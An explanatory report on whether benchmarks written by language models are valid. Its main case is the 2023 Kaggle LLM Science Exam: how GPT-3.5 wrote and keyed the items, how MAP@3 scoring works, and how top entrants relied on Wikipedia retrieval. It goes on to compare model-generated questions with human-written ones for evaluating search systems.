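# Validity of benchmarks written by language models: the Kaggle LLM Science Exam and later evidence

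## What makes a test valid, and why language models now write them

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. For large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, people have often written the questions or borrowed them from school and professional exams. Some benchmark makers now have a language model write the questions, the wrong options and the answer key. A prominent example is the Kaggle LLM Science Exam, a public competition in 2023 in which entrants built systems to answer questions that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had written from Wikipedia passages.

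This report calls the model that writes such a test the generator, and a model that takes it a solver. Both have usually learned from much of the same text, so a high score may mean that the solver understands the science, or only that it shares the generator's habits. Distinguishing between these explanations is a problem of validity, a concept that psychologists and examiners developed for tests of people.

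### The parts of an item

An item is one question together with its options and its keyed answer. NBME's *Item-Writing Guide* (2021), a manual from an American organisation that develops exams for doctors, contains a good example. A 32-year-old man comes to the office after four days of growing weakness in his limbs. He had a respiratory infection ten days ago. His sensation is intact, but he has no deep tendon reflexes. What is the most likely diagnosis? The options are Guillain-Barré syndrome, poliomyelitis, myasthenia gravis, polymyositis and acute disseminated encephalomyelitis. The keyed answer is Guillain-Barré syndrome. The other four options are distractors, wrong options meant to attract a test-taker who doesn't know the answer.

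Experts would consider all four options possible, but the item works because they would all rank Guillain-Barré as the most likely. The answer key therefore depends on agreement among people who know neurology, and nothing in the item's text can replace that agreement. NBME has stopped using an older format in which test-takers had to mark every true option, partly because they too often had to "guess what the item writer had in mind". Another language model may be rather good at guessing this when a language model wrote the item.

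The same manual gives item writers a "cover-the-options" rule, which says that a test-taker who knows the subject should usually be able to answer the question without seeing the options. An item that fails this check may test skill at comparing options more than knowledge of medicine.

### One score, several readings

A solver that picks Guillain-Barré scores one point, whatever led it to that answer. It may have learned neurology, or it may have been given an encyclopedia article on the syndrome that lists the same signs as the question. It may also favor that answer for the same reason the generator chose it.

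Testing specialists attach validity to the interpretation of a score. The standard American reference is *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published jointly by the professional bodies for education research (AERA), psychology (APA) and educational measurement (NCME). Its 2014 edition defines validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of scores for a particular use, and calls the phrase "the validity of the test" incorrect. The concept that a test is meant to measure is its construct. A score can misrepresent the construct if the test leaves part of it out, as a science test with no chemistry would, or if the score also reflects something unrelated, such as skill at spotting the longest option.

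The philosophers of science Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, carry this view over to machine learning and put it in a formula:

$$M(F) \wedge A \rightarrow I$$

Let $M(F)$ be the measured scores of a set of models $F$, $I$ the conclusion someone wants to draw from them, and $A$ the assumptions that conclusion requires. Validation then has four steps: stating the conclusion exactly, listing its assumptions, gathering evidence for and against each one, and narrowing the conclusion to what the evidence supports. A rival school holds that validity is a property of the test itself, which is valid if the construct it is meant to measure causes the differences in scores. Freiesleben and Zezulka treat the two views as compatible, with the first describing how we learn whether a test is valid and the second describing what validity is. The first is more practical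 for model-written tests, since the same set of items can support a modest conclusion well and an ambitious one badly.

A test score shows that a solver knows science only if the answer key is correct, the questions cover the subject, and the test is closed-book, meaning the solver answers from its own memory. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) sets out the usual kinds of evidence for validity. Content evidence shows whether the questions cover all of what the test is meant to measure or only the part that is easy to measure. Criterion evidence shows whether scores track an outside measure. Convergent and discriminant evidence shows whether scores correlate with those on related tests but not with those on unrelated ones.

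Interpreting a score as a sign that the solver can find and use a passage requires different evidence, most naturally a comparison of the solver's scores with and without the source text. Whether the passage is true matters less, as long as the answer key follows from it.

If a score is interpreted as "this solver answers as the generator would", key errors (items whose keyed answer is wrong, or isn't the only defensible one) do no harm. They are the most informative items, because a knowledgeable solver and an imitator of the generator answer them differently. Nobody builds a benchmark to measure this kind of imitation, but a benchmark built for another purpose may measure it anyway.

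### Stable scores can still mislead

Reliability is the consistency of scores when a test is repeated with the same or equivalent items. An unreliable test doesn't support any interpretation of its scores very well, because too much of each score is due to chance. But a highly reliable test can still measure the wrong thing.

If a generator keys 5% of the items on a science test wrongly, a solver that knows all the science scores 95%, while a solver that repeats every one of the generator's mistakes and is otherwise right scores 100%. Repeating the test gives the same scores, and lengthening it doesn't correct the ranking. With $n$ independent items and a true success rate $p$, the standard error of a score is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, which for the 95% solver is about 3 percentage points with 50 items and 0.3 points with 5,000. The five-point gap could be put down to luck on the short test but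 not on the long one, where the solver that repeats the mistakes still ranks first. AERA, APA and NCME class a wrong answer key as systematic error because it lowers validity without affecting reliability.

The statistics of machine learning lead to the same place. As Freiesleben and Zezulka write it, a model $f$ has the measured error

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{|D_e|}\sum_{(x_i,y_i)\in D_e} \ell(f(x_i),y_i),$$

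where $D_e$ is the set of test items, $x_i$ a question, $y_i$ its keyed answer and $\ell$ the penalty for a mismatch. This number is a fair estimate of the error on new items under three conditions. The items must be independent of the models, so that no model has trained on them; they must be independent draws from one distribution; and there must be enough of them. For a model-written test, that distribution is whatever this generator, with this prompt and this filter, would go on producing. A score can satisfy all three conditions and generalise perfectly to more of the generator's questions, keyed in the generator's way. Getting from there to science takes a further assumption, and a larger sample does nothing to support it.

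### How well benchmarks in general meet the standard

Human-written benchmarks don't set a good example either. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) started with 46,114 papers from the proceedings of six leading conferences, dated 2018 to 2024. They searched these by keyword, screened the results with a language model and then read the remaining papers by hand, which left 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models. Twenty-nine experts coded each paper for what it measured, how, and with what justification.

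Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness", which people define in many ways. Only 53.4% offered any evidence that the benchmark measured its target, and the reviewers' generous count could include an author's suggestion that the design better captured what users want. Just 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models. Of the benchmarks, 40.0% included multiple-choice questions and 31.2% contained items generated by a language model.

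The review has weaknesses. When two reviewers coded the same paper, which happened for a random sample of 46, their agreement beyond chance averaged 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The review also omits benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper. Still, the shortfalls are too large to be explained by inconsistent coding. Model-written tests should therefore be compared with the tests people actually write, which reflect their writers' habits. One example in the review is the AIME, an American mathematics exam taken without a calculator. Its writers pick numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a solver's success there is a poor guide to how it handles larger numbers.

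### Why let a model write the test

Good test questions are expensive to produce. NBME advises that a reproducible score typically takes 100 or more multiple-choice questions, and committees write and review the questions for its own exams. By contrast, *YourBench* (2025), an open-source system that turns documents into tests, produced multiple-choice sets in seven subjects from a few Wikipedia pages each, taking under five minutes and costing under $2 per subject. That price covers only running the models; having an expert check the answer keys would cost extra.

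In *BenchBench*, Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026) identify saturation as one pressure towards automating benchmark writing, because developers optimise against a fixed test until the best models all score near the top and it no longer separates them. If experts take a year to write a replacement, it may be partly obsolete by the time it is released.

Contamination, the presence of test items in the text on which solvers trained, also threatens validity. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) presents a search engine for exact strings in web-scale text collections and uses it to look for benchmark questions in three such collections, the latest a web crawl from January 2025. The search found large numbers of questions from many widely used benchmarks, including MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across dozens of subjects, which developers have used to test nearly every new model. Newer benchmarks did not appear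 in the older collections but had begun to appear in the recent ones. A generator can supply items that no solver has seen. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) argues that this should help even when the solver has trained on the source text, because the problem built from that text is still new.

I think "should help" is about as far as the argument goes.

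A model that has memorised the article a question is based on can more easily answer the question without having seen it before, and once a question is published, later models may train on it. Bean and colleagues therefore recommend checking generated questions for contamination too.

Finally, some subjects have no test. Truong, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Generating Valid Context-Specific Benchmarks through Expert Guidance*, worked with social workers in American schools who describe a classroom scene to a chatbot and ask for questions to raise with the teacher. No public benchmark covers that task, and earlier workshops with the social workers had produced only 16 example prompts. A language model can generate more from these examples, but the results are often unrealistic, repetitive or irrelevant. Truong and colleagues therefore check four properties: coverage of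 the task, variety, realistic content and realistic style. These can conflict, since trying to increase variety may produce prompts that no social worker would write.

### From passage to score

Systems that write multiple-choice tests from source text differ in detail, but they follow roughly these steps, each of which can introduce its own kind of fault.

1. Someone chooses the source text, and software cuts it into passages. *YourBench* gives the generator each passage along with a summary of the whole document, because a table on its own, say, may make little sense. Whatever the sources omit, the test omits, and an error in a passage can travel into the key.

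2. The generator writes a question. The prompt may fix its type and difficulty; Zheng and colleagues also set quotas for topics and formats, and order further batches until the generator has filled them. The question may be trivial, may copy the passage's wording, or may make sense only to a reader with the passage in view.

3. The generator names the answer, which becomes the key. It may misread the passage, or settle on one of several defensible answers. *YourBench* requires the generator to quote the words that support its answer. A program then rates how closely each quotation matches the passage, averages the ratings, and drops the item unless the average exceeds 0.85. This catches invented quotations. A genuine quotation that fails to support the answer gets through.

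4. The generator writes the distractors. One of them may be correct as well, which makes the key indefensible. Or they may all be so feeble, or so unlike the keyed answer in length and tone, that a solver can eliminate them without knowing the subject.

5. A filter decides which items stay. Software can remove near-duplicates. For harder judgements, Zheng and colleagues have a panel of models attempt every item and a further model flag those that look ambiguous or wrongly keyed. If these models share the generator's misconceptions, a wrong key passes; if they find a sound item too hard, they may flag it as faulty.

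6. The solver answers, and a program compares its choice with the key. The program has no access to the truth of the matter, so every key error left in the test costs a knowledgeable solver a point and may hand one to a solver that errs as the generator did. The conditions count here too: with the source passage supplied, the same items measure reading and search more than memory.

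## The Kaggle LLM Science Exam: how it was made, scored and won

Kaggle is Google's website for machine-learning contests. The organisers of a contest publish some example data, entrants build systems that make predictions, and the site ranks these by their scores on test data that entrants never see. The LLM Science Exam ended in October 2023. *LLM4Science*, the code repository of a team that came 91st out of 2,665, credits the contest to Will Lifferth, Walter Reade and Addison Howard. Entrants copied much of the organisers' description into tutorials, notebooks and repositories like this one, and this section relies on those documents for how the exam was made.

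### How GPT-3.5 wrote the test

According to a Chinese tutorial on the contest, misleadingly titled *java mongodb 并表 group 查询 Bson* (泠之屋, 2023), the organisers gave GPT-3.5 snippets of Wikipedia text on a range of scientific topics and asked it to write multiple-choice questions with known answers. They then filtered out the easy questions. Each question has five options, A to E. The organisers published 200 questions with their answers, mainly to show the format, and kept about 4,000 more for scoring. They didn't publish the Wikipedia passages.

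*Kaggle*, an entrant's notebook, repeats the organisers' definition of the answer column as the "most correct answer, as defined by the generating LLM". GPT-3.5 alone therefore selected the answers in the key. "Most correct" allows for several options to be partly right, as in the item on Guillain-Barré syndrome.

The organisers do not say how they identified the easy questions they filtered out. They may have dropped questions that some weaker model answered correctly, or they may have asked GPT-3.5 to rate the difficulty, and the two methods would produce different tests. They also do not give the prompt or the number of questions removed, or say whether a person checked the answer keys. Without such a check, nobody can tell how many of a solver's lost marks are due to its own mistakes and how many are due to GPT-3.5's.

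Xinyao0118, in *LLM_Science_Exam*, reproduces one of the 200 published items in full. It asks for the most popular explanation for the shower-curtain effect, in which a curtain billows inwards while the shower runs. The options, slightly reworded, are:

- A: A difference in pressure between the shower and the room
- B: A fall in velocity that raises the pressure
- C: Air moving over the curtain's outer side
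- D: The use of cold water
- E: Bernoulli's principle

The keyed answer is E. Since the question is about which explanation is most popular, a solver could look the answer up in an encyclopedia but couldn't work it out from physics. Options A and B overlap with E because Bernoulli's principle also relates velocity to pressure.

The position of the keyed answer is little help in guessing it. The counts in *Kaggle* total 37 keys at A, 48 at B, 44 at C, 38 at D and 33 at E. Assigning the letters at random would produce a spread at least this uneven nearly half the time.

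### What the organisers wanted to find out

The contest was inspired by OpenBookQA, a set of 5,957 four-option science questions from the Allen Institute for AI. The questions come with a "book" of 1,326 scientific facts, which solvers need to combine with general knowledge. 泠之屋 reports that strong neural models scored about 50% on it, while people scored 92%. By 2023 many such benchmarks were easy for the best models, and the organisers wanted to know whether a language model could write harder ones.

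The organisers framed this as a contest between a large model and smaller ones. The largest models then running on Kaggle had about 10 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The organisers put GPT-3.5 at 175 billion, the figure OpenAI had published for the earlier GPT-3. They thought it would be a really interesting result about what small models can do if one did very well on a test written by a model more than ten times its size. If the larger model could stump the smaller ones, that would suggest language models can usefully test each other.

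The rules limited the size of the solvers. Entrants submitted a notebook (a file of runnable code), which Kaggle ran on its own machines without internet access. Each notebook had up to nine hours to run, or about eight seconds for each of the 4,000 questions. But entrants could upload public data with their code, including a copy of Wikipedia.

### Scoring by MAP@3

A solver could name up to three options per question, in order of preference. The scoring rule was mean average precision at 3, or MAP@3:

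$$\text{MAP@3} = \frac{1}{U}\sum_{u=1}^{U}\bigl[P_u(1)\,r_u(1) + P_u(2)\,r_u(2) + P_u(3)\,r_u(3)\bigr]$$

Here $U$ is the number of questions. For question $u$, $P_u(k)$ is the share of the solver's first $k$ choices that are correct, and $r_u(k)$ is 1 if the choice in position $k$ is the keyed answer and 0 otherwise. Each question has only one keyed answer, so the solver earns 1 point for ranking it first, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third, and 0 otherwise. Repeating an option earns no extra points, because the scoring counts the keyed answer only once.

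Suppose a solver answers the shower-curtain item with A, E, B. Its first choice is wrong, so $r_u(1) = 0$. Its second is the keyed answer, so $r_u(2) = 1$, and one of its first two choices is correct, so $P_u(2) = 1/2$. The third choice adds nothing, and the solver scores half a point on the item.

A solver that guesses at random is equally likely to have the keyed answer in each of the five possible places, two of which it doesn't submit. Its expected score is

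$$\frac{1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + 0 + 0}{5} = \frac{11}{30} \approx 0.367.$$

Partial knowledge raises the expected score quickly. A solver that can always rule out two distractors and guesses the order of the remaining three options has an expected score of $(1 + 1/2 + 1/3)/3 \approx 0.611$. If it can rule out three and guesses between the last two, its expected score is 0.75.

A MAP@3 score can also be higher than ordinary accuracy. If a solver scores $S$, its first choice matches the key on a share of questions between $2S - 1$ (if it ranks the keyed answer second on every miss) and $S$ (if it earns nothing on every miss). A score of 0.92 could therefore mean an accuracy anywhere from 84% to 92%.

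### How the scores rose

Kaggle kept two leaderboards. The public one, visible during the contest, used only part of the hidden test, and the private one decided the final ranking. Entrants could tune their systems to the public score by submitting repeatedly, so the private score is the better measure of performance.

泠之屋 lists notebooks that entrants shared, with their public scores. The first trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, on the 200 published items, pairing each question with each of its five options. It scored 0.545, well above chance but below what a solver would get by reliably ruling out two wrong options and guessing among the rest.

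Entrants then used GPT-3.5 to generate more questions. One of them, Leonid Kulyk, generated 1,000 from Wikipedia, pooled them with the official 200 and trained on 90% of the total, scoring 0.709. Another, Radek, scored 0.723 with only 500 generated questions. Radek later added 6,000 more and trained three models. A notebook that averaged the models' probabilities scored 0.737, and another that combined their predictions by voting scored 0.759.

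Both the generated items and a change of solver may have contributed to this rise. Kulyk and Radek used DeBERTa-v3-large, a newer and stronger model than BERT, and 泠之屋 reports no run of it on the official 200 alone. Radek's first model also beat Kulyk's with fewer items, so the number of items can't be the whole explanation.

The next method was to add relevant Wikipedia passages to each question, and an entrant called jjinho showed how to find them. A small language model converts every passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and does the same for the question and its options. The program then puts the passages with the closest embeddings before the question.

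When another entrant gave such passages to a DeBERTa model that had trained without them, the model scored only 0.771. A model that had also trained with passages reached 0.807, so it seems models had to learn to use the text. Later notebooks reached 0.846 by combining several models, and a Longformer model, which can read longer texts, scored 0.862 with a collection of 270,000 Wikipedia articles. The highest score in the tutorial is 0.872, from a notebook that used Platypus2-70B, a model with 70 billion parameters, with Wikipedia search.

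*This is 10th Solution For Kaggle LLM Science Competition* reports that both of the team's final submissions had a public score of 0.930 and a private score of 0.923. CLIST, a site that collects contest results, lists teams that finished lower.

| System or final place | Wikipedia text supplied | Public score | Final score | Recorded by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, 200 official items | no | 0.545 | – | 泠之屋 |
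| DeBERTa, plus 1,000 generated items | no | 0.709 | – | 泠之屋 |
| Three DeBERTa models, voting | no | 0.759 | – | 泠之屋 |
| DeBERTa, text added only at test time | yes | 0.771 | – | 泠之屋 |
| DeBERTa, trained with text | yes | 0.807 | – | 泠之屋 |
| Platypus2-70B | yes | 0.872 | – | 泠之屋 |
| 10th place | yes | 0.930 | 0.923 | *This is 10th Solution For Kaggle LLM Science Competition* |
| 35th place | – | – | 0.91 | CLIST |
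| 273rd place | – | – | 0.89 | CLIST |
| 1,850th place | – | – | 0.71 | CLIST |

An announcement on Business Wire, a press-release service, names the winners as Philipp Singer, Pascal Pfeiffer and Yauhen Babakhin. Since the private score decided the ranking, they must have scored at least the tenth team's 0.923. Scores near the top were close, with 35th place within about 0.013 of tenth.

### What the leading teams did

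*Kaggle_LLMコンペの攻略法を解説* (早野, 2023), a set of slides by an entrant, summarises several of the best solutions. The winners cut all of Wikipedia into chunks of 512 characters, without trying to pick out the science articles, and searched it with several embedding models. They answered the questions with an ensemble of models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, storing each parameter in 8 bits to fit the models into Kaggle's memory.

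The second-placed team used DeBERTa-large and a second model to re-rank the search results. They also trained a model on questions whose options did not include the right answer, and added it to their ensemble. The sixth-placed team combined DeBERTa with a 7-billion-parameter model. For some of the questions on which these models had the lowest confidence, the team used a 70-billion-parameter model to judge whether the candidate answers were true.

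The tenth-place team also spent much of its effort on search. Midway through the contest, when its public score was 0.843, the team tried replacing the small model that computed the embeddings. One replacement raised the score to 0.851 and another lowered it to 0.822, a difference of almost 0.03, although this model did not answer the questions itself. The team also enlarged the collection it searched from 270,000 rows to about 6 million and combined the results of three search methods.

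早野's own system also depended on retrieved text. Its accuracy stalled between 70 and 80 per cent when the model was given only the question and options, and rose above 90 per cent once the input included retrieved text. 早野 later thought that search had been the key to the contest and that the number of training items had mattered much less, and regretted spending so long on the latter.

### How entrants imitated the generator

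The organisers published only 200 items, too few to train on comfortably, but they also disclosed which model wrote the test and what kind of text it had worked from. Anyone with an OpenAI account could therefore generate another 150,000 questions in roughly the same style, which would be impossible to request from the people who wrote a medical exam.

The tenth team used GPT-3.5 to generate about 150,000 items from Wikipedia pages, then added sets shared by other entrants and 17,000 items from MMLU. This gave them around 360,000 items, of which they had time to use about 303,000. 早野 trained on roughly 100,000 items. OpenAI's terms forbade using its models' output to develop competing models, but 早野 judged this use acceptable, partly because the organisers were distributing GPT-3.5's questions as training data.

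Some entrants copied the form of the exam in detail. One spent $70 generating about 70,000 rows of data to improve document search, and pasted length statistics into the prompt. Questions were to average 14.22 tokens (words or pieces of words) and range from 4 to 49, while answer options were to average 30.84 tokens and range from 1 to 100. The entrant also requested "broad, challenging, long, detailed" questions and the sentence in the source text that supported each answer. The entrant gained little from the data and published it, and the third-placed competitor used it successfully.

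rbiswasfc, in *llm-science-exam*, the sixth-placed team's code, trains its solver on a large number of multiple-choice questions and then again on difficult ones. This looks like an attempt to match the exam's filter as well as its generator, although it would also be a sensible way to train for any hard test.

The imitation items could be very close to the originals. One published exam item asks about the effect of Modified Newtonian Dynamics, a rival to dark matter, on the "missing" mass in clusters of galaxies. The 500 extra items that *Kaggle* loads for training include a question on the same theory, and three of its options begin with the same words as options in the exam item. The notebook holds back some of the official items to test its solver but trains on all 500 extra ones. The solver can therefore train on a near-copy of a held-back question, which would make the notebook's estimate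 of its performance too high.

Other imitations were not about science. The same 500 items include a question about the career of the actress Fay McKenzie. Items in this style later became training data for other models, and one such dataset, *a1 science kaggle llm*, includes a question about when a monastery on Mount Athos was consecrated. Both questions still have the right format for practising for the Kaggle exam.

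The tenth-place team tested combinations of their models on 500 items written by GPT-3.5 and 500 written by the newer GPT-4, and reported scores of 0.915 and 0.909 respectively. Because GPT-3.5 had written the hidden test, they chose to submit the combinations that did better on the GPT-3.5 items.

This was a reasonable way to try to win, but it made little difference. Two combinations they rejected scored 0.924 on the private leaderboard, compared with 0.923 for the two they chose. Even over the full 4,000 questions, a gap of 0.001 is four points.

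### Did small models pass a large model's test?

By the organisers' standard, the smaller models succeeded. The premise that entrants would be limited to much smaller models had weakened a little by the end, because some entrants ran a 70-billion-parameter model on Kaggle's hardware, which 早野 had thought impossible at any useful speed. But the second-placed team relied on DeBERTa-large. The version that most entrants used has 304 million parameters, less than 1/500 of the organisers' figure for GPT-3.5.

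The number of parameters in the generator is a poor guide to how hard its questions are. GPT-3.5 wrote each question from a Wikipedia passage. A solver with a good search system retrieves much the same passage and then has to work out which option fits the text. A small model can do this well with little scientific knowledge of its own.

If the small models had failed, that result would also have been hard to interpret. The organisers would have counted it as a sign that language models can write demanding tests, but wrong answer keys could also have caused low scores. If the keys were assigned at random, even a scientist who knew every correct answer would be expected to score only 0.367. To rule out wrong keys, the organisers would have needed scores from solvers already known to be competent, such as human scientists. OpenBookQA had a human score for comparison, but the organisers' description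 of the exam gives none.

The leaderboard is a poor measure of what a solver knows from memory, because the scores near the top come from systems that looked things up. The best closed-book score in 泠之屋's list, 0.759, is about what a solver would get by narrowing every question to two options and guessing between them. The models behind that score had trained on thousands of questions written by GPT-3.5, and may have learned some science from them or learned what GPT-3.5's right answers tend to look like.

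A high score is much better evidence that a system can find relevant text and use it to choose an answer. 早野's results with and without retrieved text support this directly, although they come from successive versions of one system that may have differed in other ways. The tenth team's trials with different embedding models also support it.

Some of a score like 0.92 may come from having learned GPT-3.5's habits, but how much is hard to say. The tenth team's two validation sets are the closest thing to a test, since a solver that depended heavily on those habits should do worse on questions from another generator. Scores on the two sets differed by only 0.006. With 500 items in each set, each score has a standard error of roughly 0.01, so the difference could easily be chance. On these figures, a large drop in score from changing the generator looks unlikely.

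But GPT-4 came from the same company as GPT-3.5 and may share many of its tendencies, including some of its mistakes. Questions that people wrote from the same Wikipedia passages would have made a better comparison.

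## Questions written from Wikipedia passages

A language model given a passage can easily write a question by picking a fact the passage states, removing part of the sentence and asking for the missing part. The missing part becomes the keyed answer, and the passage is the only evidence that it is right.

### The shower-curtain item

The published Kaggle item on the most popular explanation for the shower-curtain effect seems to have been written this way. It very likely came from Wikipedia's article on the effect, which contains nearly the same words: "The most popular explanation given for the shower-curtain effect is Bernoulli's principle."

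The other four options seem to come from the same article. It mentions a pressure difference between the inside and outside of the shower, which is option A. It explains that faster air has lower pressure, which option B reverses, and that the air moves along the inside of the curtain, which option C changes to the outside. It also mentions cold water, option D, as an objection to a rival theory.

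Physicists have not settled why shower curtains billow inwards. On the Bernoulli account, the spray drags air along with it, the moving air has a lower pressure, and the still air outside pushes the curtain in. Peter Olson, a professor of Earth and planetary sciences, gave this explanation to the Johns Hopkins News-Letter, a student newspaper, in 2009. Curtains also billow in cold showers, which counts against a rival theory that hot air rises out over the curtain while cooler air pushes in underneath. A computer simulation by David Schmidt of the University of Massachusetts supported neither theory. In the simulation, the spray drove a horizontal vortex, and the low pressure at its centre sucked the curtain inwards. Schmidt won a 2001 Ig Nobel Prize, an award for research that makes people laugh, for what the prize-givers called a partial solution.

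The answer key is defensible because the question asks only which explanation is most popular. But a physicist who accepts the vortex explanation and reads the question as asking about the cause should choose option A, and can then earn at most half a point. A solver that knows nothing about fluids but has memorised Wikipedia's sentence earns a full point. If that sentence had named another theory, GPT-3.5 would presumably have marked that one correct, even though the physics would be the same.

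### Remembering, finding and working out

A solver can answer a question written from a Wikipedia passage by remembering the passage from training, finding it with a search, or reasoning from other knowledge. Only the first two are possible for the shower-curtain item, while a solver could use any of the three to answer a question about why metal feels colder than wood.

A score doesn't reveal which route a solver took. Suppose a search finds the source passage for a share $h$ of the questions, and the solver answers a share $g$ of those correctly. On the rest it falls back on its closed-book accuracy $c$. Its score is then

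$$S = hg + (1-h)c.$$

A solver with no search and $c = 0.9$ scores 0.9. A solver with $c = 0.5$, $h = 0.8$ and $g = 1$ also scores 0.9, although it answers far fewer questions correctly without search. The value of $c$ is itself a mixture, since a closed-book answer may come from memory, reasoning or clues in the options.

Without seeing the passage, systems can also beat chance on reading tests written by people. Liusie and Raina (2022) start from this finding in *World Knowledge in Multiple Choice Reading Comprehension*. They propose measuring how many options remain plausible given the system's output, and how much information the passage adds. People could often answer the same questions as the system without the passage.

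*Analysis of the Cambridge Multiple-Choice Questions Reading Dataset* (2023) reports that on RACE++, a standard set of reading questions, a system trained without passages answered 59.4% correctly, against 86.8% for one trained with them. On Cambridge English exams at the advanced C1 level, the figures were 51.4% and 56.9%. The small gap at C1 could mean that the questions hardly need the passage, or that the system couldn't follow a difficult text. The second is more likely, because accuracy without the passage was about the same at every exam level.

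### How OpenBookQA differs

OpenBookQA, the human-written set that inspired the Kaggle exam, is designed so that solvers can't rely on lookup alone and have to apply a fact from its "book" to a new situation. The book might contain the fact that metals conduct heat, and the question might ask which of four spoons will burn your hand if you leave it in hot soup. A solver that finds the fact still has to know that steel is a metal. According to the Allen Institute for AI's *OpenBookQA Dataset* (2018), the designers also made sure that two simple programs, one based on retrieval and one on which words tend to occur together, got the questions wrong.

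GPT-3.5's question about shower curtains has no second step. Kaggle entrants' scores rose substantially when they added Wikipedia text, which suggests that many of the hidden questions had no second step either.

The strength of OpenBookQA's defences depended on the programs they were built against. The first system on the institute's list of top submissions is a model with 11 billion parameters that uses retrieval. Models' ability to answer from memory has since become a larger problem. *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5, given no text, answered 75 of 100 questions from QASC, another science set whose questions require combining facts. That may be fine in a test of science, but a test of retrieval measures little when a model can answer most of the questions without retrieving anything.

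### Borrowed words and missing context

If questions reuse the wording of their source, a simple keyword search should find the source easily. In *Healthier LLMs*, Feldman, Harris and colleagues (2026) used 7,929 multiple-choice questions that a language model had written from UK Government health guidance, each from a single passage. They searched all 5,358 passages with BM25, an old method that ranks texts by the words they share with the query. It ranked the right passage first for 65% of the questions and in the top ten for 91%. The figures for EmbeddingGemma, one of the embedding models they tested, were 27% and 69%.

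Any question about a passage has to share some words with it, so these figures alone don't prove that the generator copied too much. A comparison with people's wording is more informative. *The "Curse of Knowledge" in LLM Query Simulation* (Ma, Wanyan and colleagues, 2026) compares search queries written by crowd workers with 77,004 written by eight language models for the same 100 topics, each with a short story about someone who needs information. In one story, a friend worries about mad cow disease after a trip to Britain. A person might search for the symptoms in humans, but one model's query included "prion disease" and "variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob", terms the friend would learn only from the search results.

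Ma and colleagues flagged a term if it was prominent in relevant documents but absent from both the story and every human query. Such terms made up 7.4% of the meaningful concepts in the models' queries and occurred in 97 of the 100 topics. Two of the five prompts showed the models text or terms from relevant documents, which may have raised the figure. Human checkers upheld only 68.2% of the flags, even on a lenient standard, and the flagged terms explained less than 2% of the variation in overall evaluation results. Still, flagged terms appeared under all five prompts, including one that told the models to avoid unsupported concepts.

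Other questions include too little of the passage to stand alone. One item in the style of the Kaggle exam asks for a highlight of Leer Lutheran Church "as mentioned in the provided Wikipedia excerpt", but no excerpt is provided. The keyed answer is an altar painting, but one of the distractors is a bell tower, which could reasonably be considered a highlight too. *Automating Multi-Hop RAG Evaluation via TRIAD* (2026) uses a model to screen out questions like this. The model's prompt includes examples of bad questions, such as one asking which invention "the provided context" attributes to Nikola Tesla.

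People with a document in front of them also write questions that are ambiguous without it. *T²-RAGBench* (2025), by Strich, Isgorur and colleagues, adapted existing questions about company reports. Financial experts examined samples and judged that only 11.8% of the original, human-written questions had a single correct answer for a reader without the report. After a language model added details such as the company's name and the year, 93% did. These details also raised the average question length from 19.0 to 34.3 tokens. Long, specific questions are easier to search with, but people seldom type them.

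### Do they rank search systems as real questions do?

Kucia and Gawlik (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, tested this with a chatbot for students at Warsaw University of Technology. Google's Gemini Notebook wrote 1,851 questions from the faculty's web pages and documents, and 89 students supplied 322 questions they had recently needed answered. The model's questions, such as "What administrative conditions must a student meet to register for the next semester?", averaged 15.7 words, while the students' questions, such as "Timetable?", averaged 6.8.

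The main measure was how often the right page appeared among the first five search results. Three search set-ups scored 0.82 to 0.90 on the model's questions and 0.53 to 0.55 on the students'. The student scores cover only the 165 questions that a single page could answer. The other 49% of student questions needed live data or personal details, or were too vague, and a generator working from documents wouldn't produce such questions.

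The set-up that combined embeddings with BM25 was best on the model's questions, at 0.896. On the students' questions it scored 0.527, against 0.545 for the same software with embeddings alone, which was also faster. A clear lead on the generated questions thus disappeared on the real ones, but the difference of three questions out of 165 is too small to support Kucia and Gawlik's description of the ranking as inverting. More worryingly, their other baseline, a program that always returned the five most requested pages whatever the question, would also score 0.545 on the students' questions, as much as the best search set-up, but only 0.233 on the generated set.

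Other comparisons are more favorable to generated questions. In *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (2025), van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx used two public question sets based on Wikipedia and two sets of real queries to a software company's assistants. For each set, GPT-4o wrote 100 questions from the same documents. They compared four search settings, which differed in how many passages the assistant received and how closely these had to match the query. They measured agreement with Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 when two tests rank the settings identically and −1 when one ranking reverses the other. The model-written and human-written questions ranked the settings similarly when final answers were scored on wording or meaning, with average $\tau$ between 0.67 and 0.84. But four settings make only six pairs, so one swapped pair changes $\tau$ by a third.

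Agreement was only 0.08 on a measure of how well the search ranked the relevant passages. The top passage was usually enough to answer GPT-4o's questions, probably because each was written from one document, whereas human questions often needed several passages. When van Elburg and colleagues kept the search fixed and changed the model that wrote the answers, the two kinds of test often disagreed, and $\tau$ was negative on some measures.

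Generated questions also tend to be easier. *Synthetic Test Collections for Retrieval Evaluation* (2024) found that every type of search system scored higher on them. In *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation*, Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues (2025) analysed systems entered in TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations, on 51 real queries and 31 model-written ones. With human judges, GPT-4's queries raised scores by 0.059 on a standard 0-to-1 measure of ranking quality, after allowing for differences such as query length. Rahmani and colleagues conclude that the bias may affect absolute scores considerably but comparisons between systems less. *SynDL* (2024) is consistent with this, with a $\tau$ of 0.857 between its system ranking and that of a human-judged test. But SynDL also uses a model to judge which passages are relevant, so this figure doesn't isolate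 the effect of the questions.

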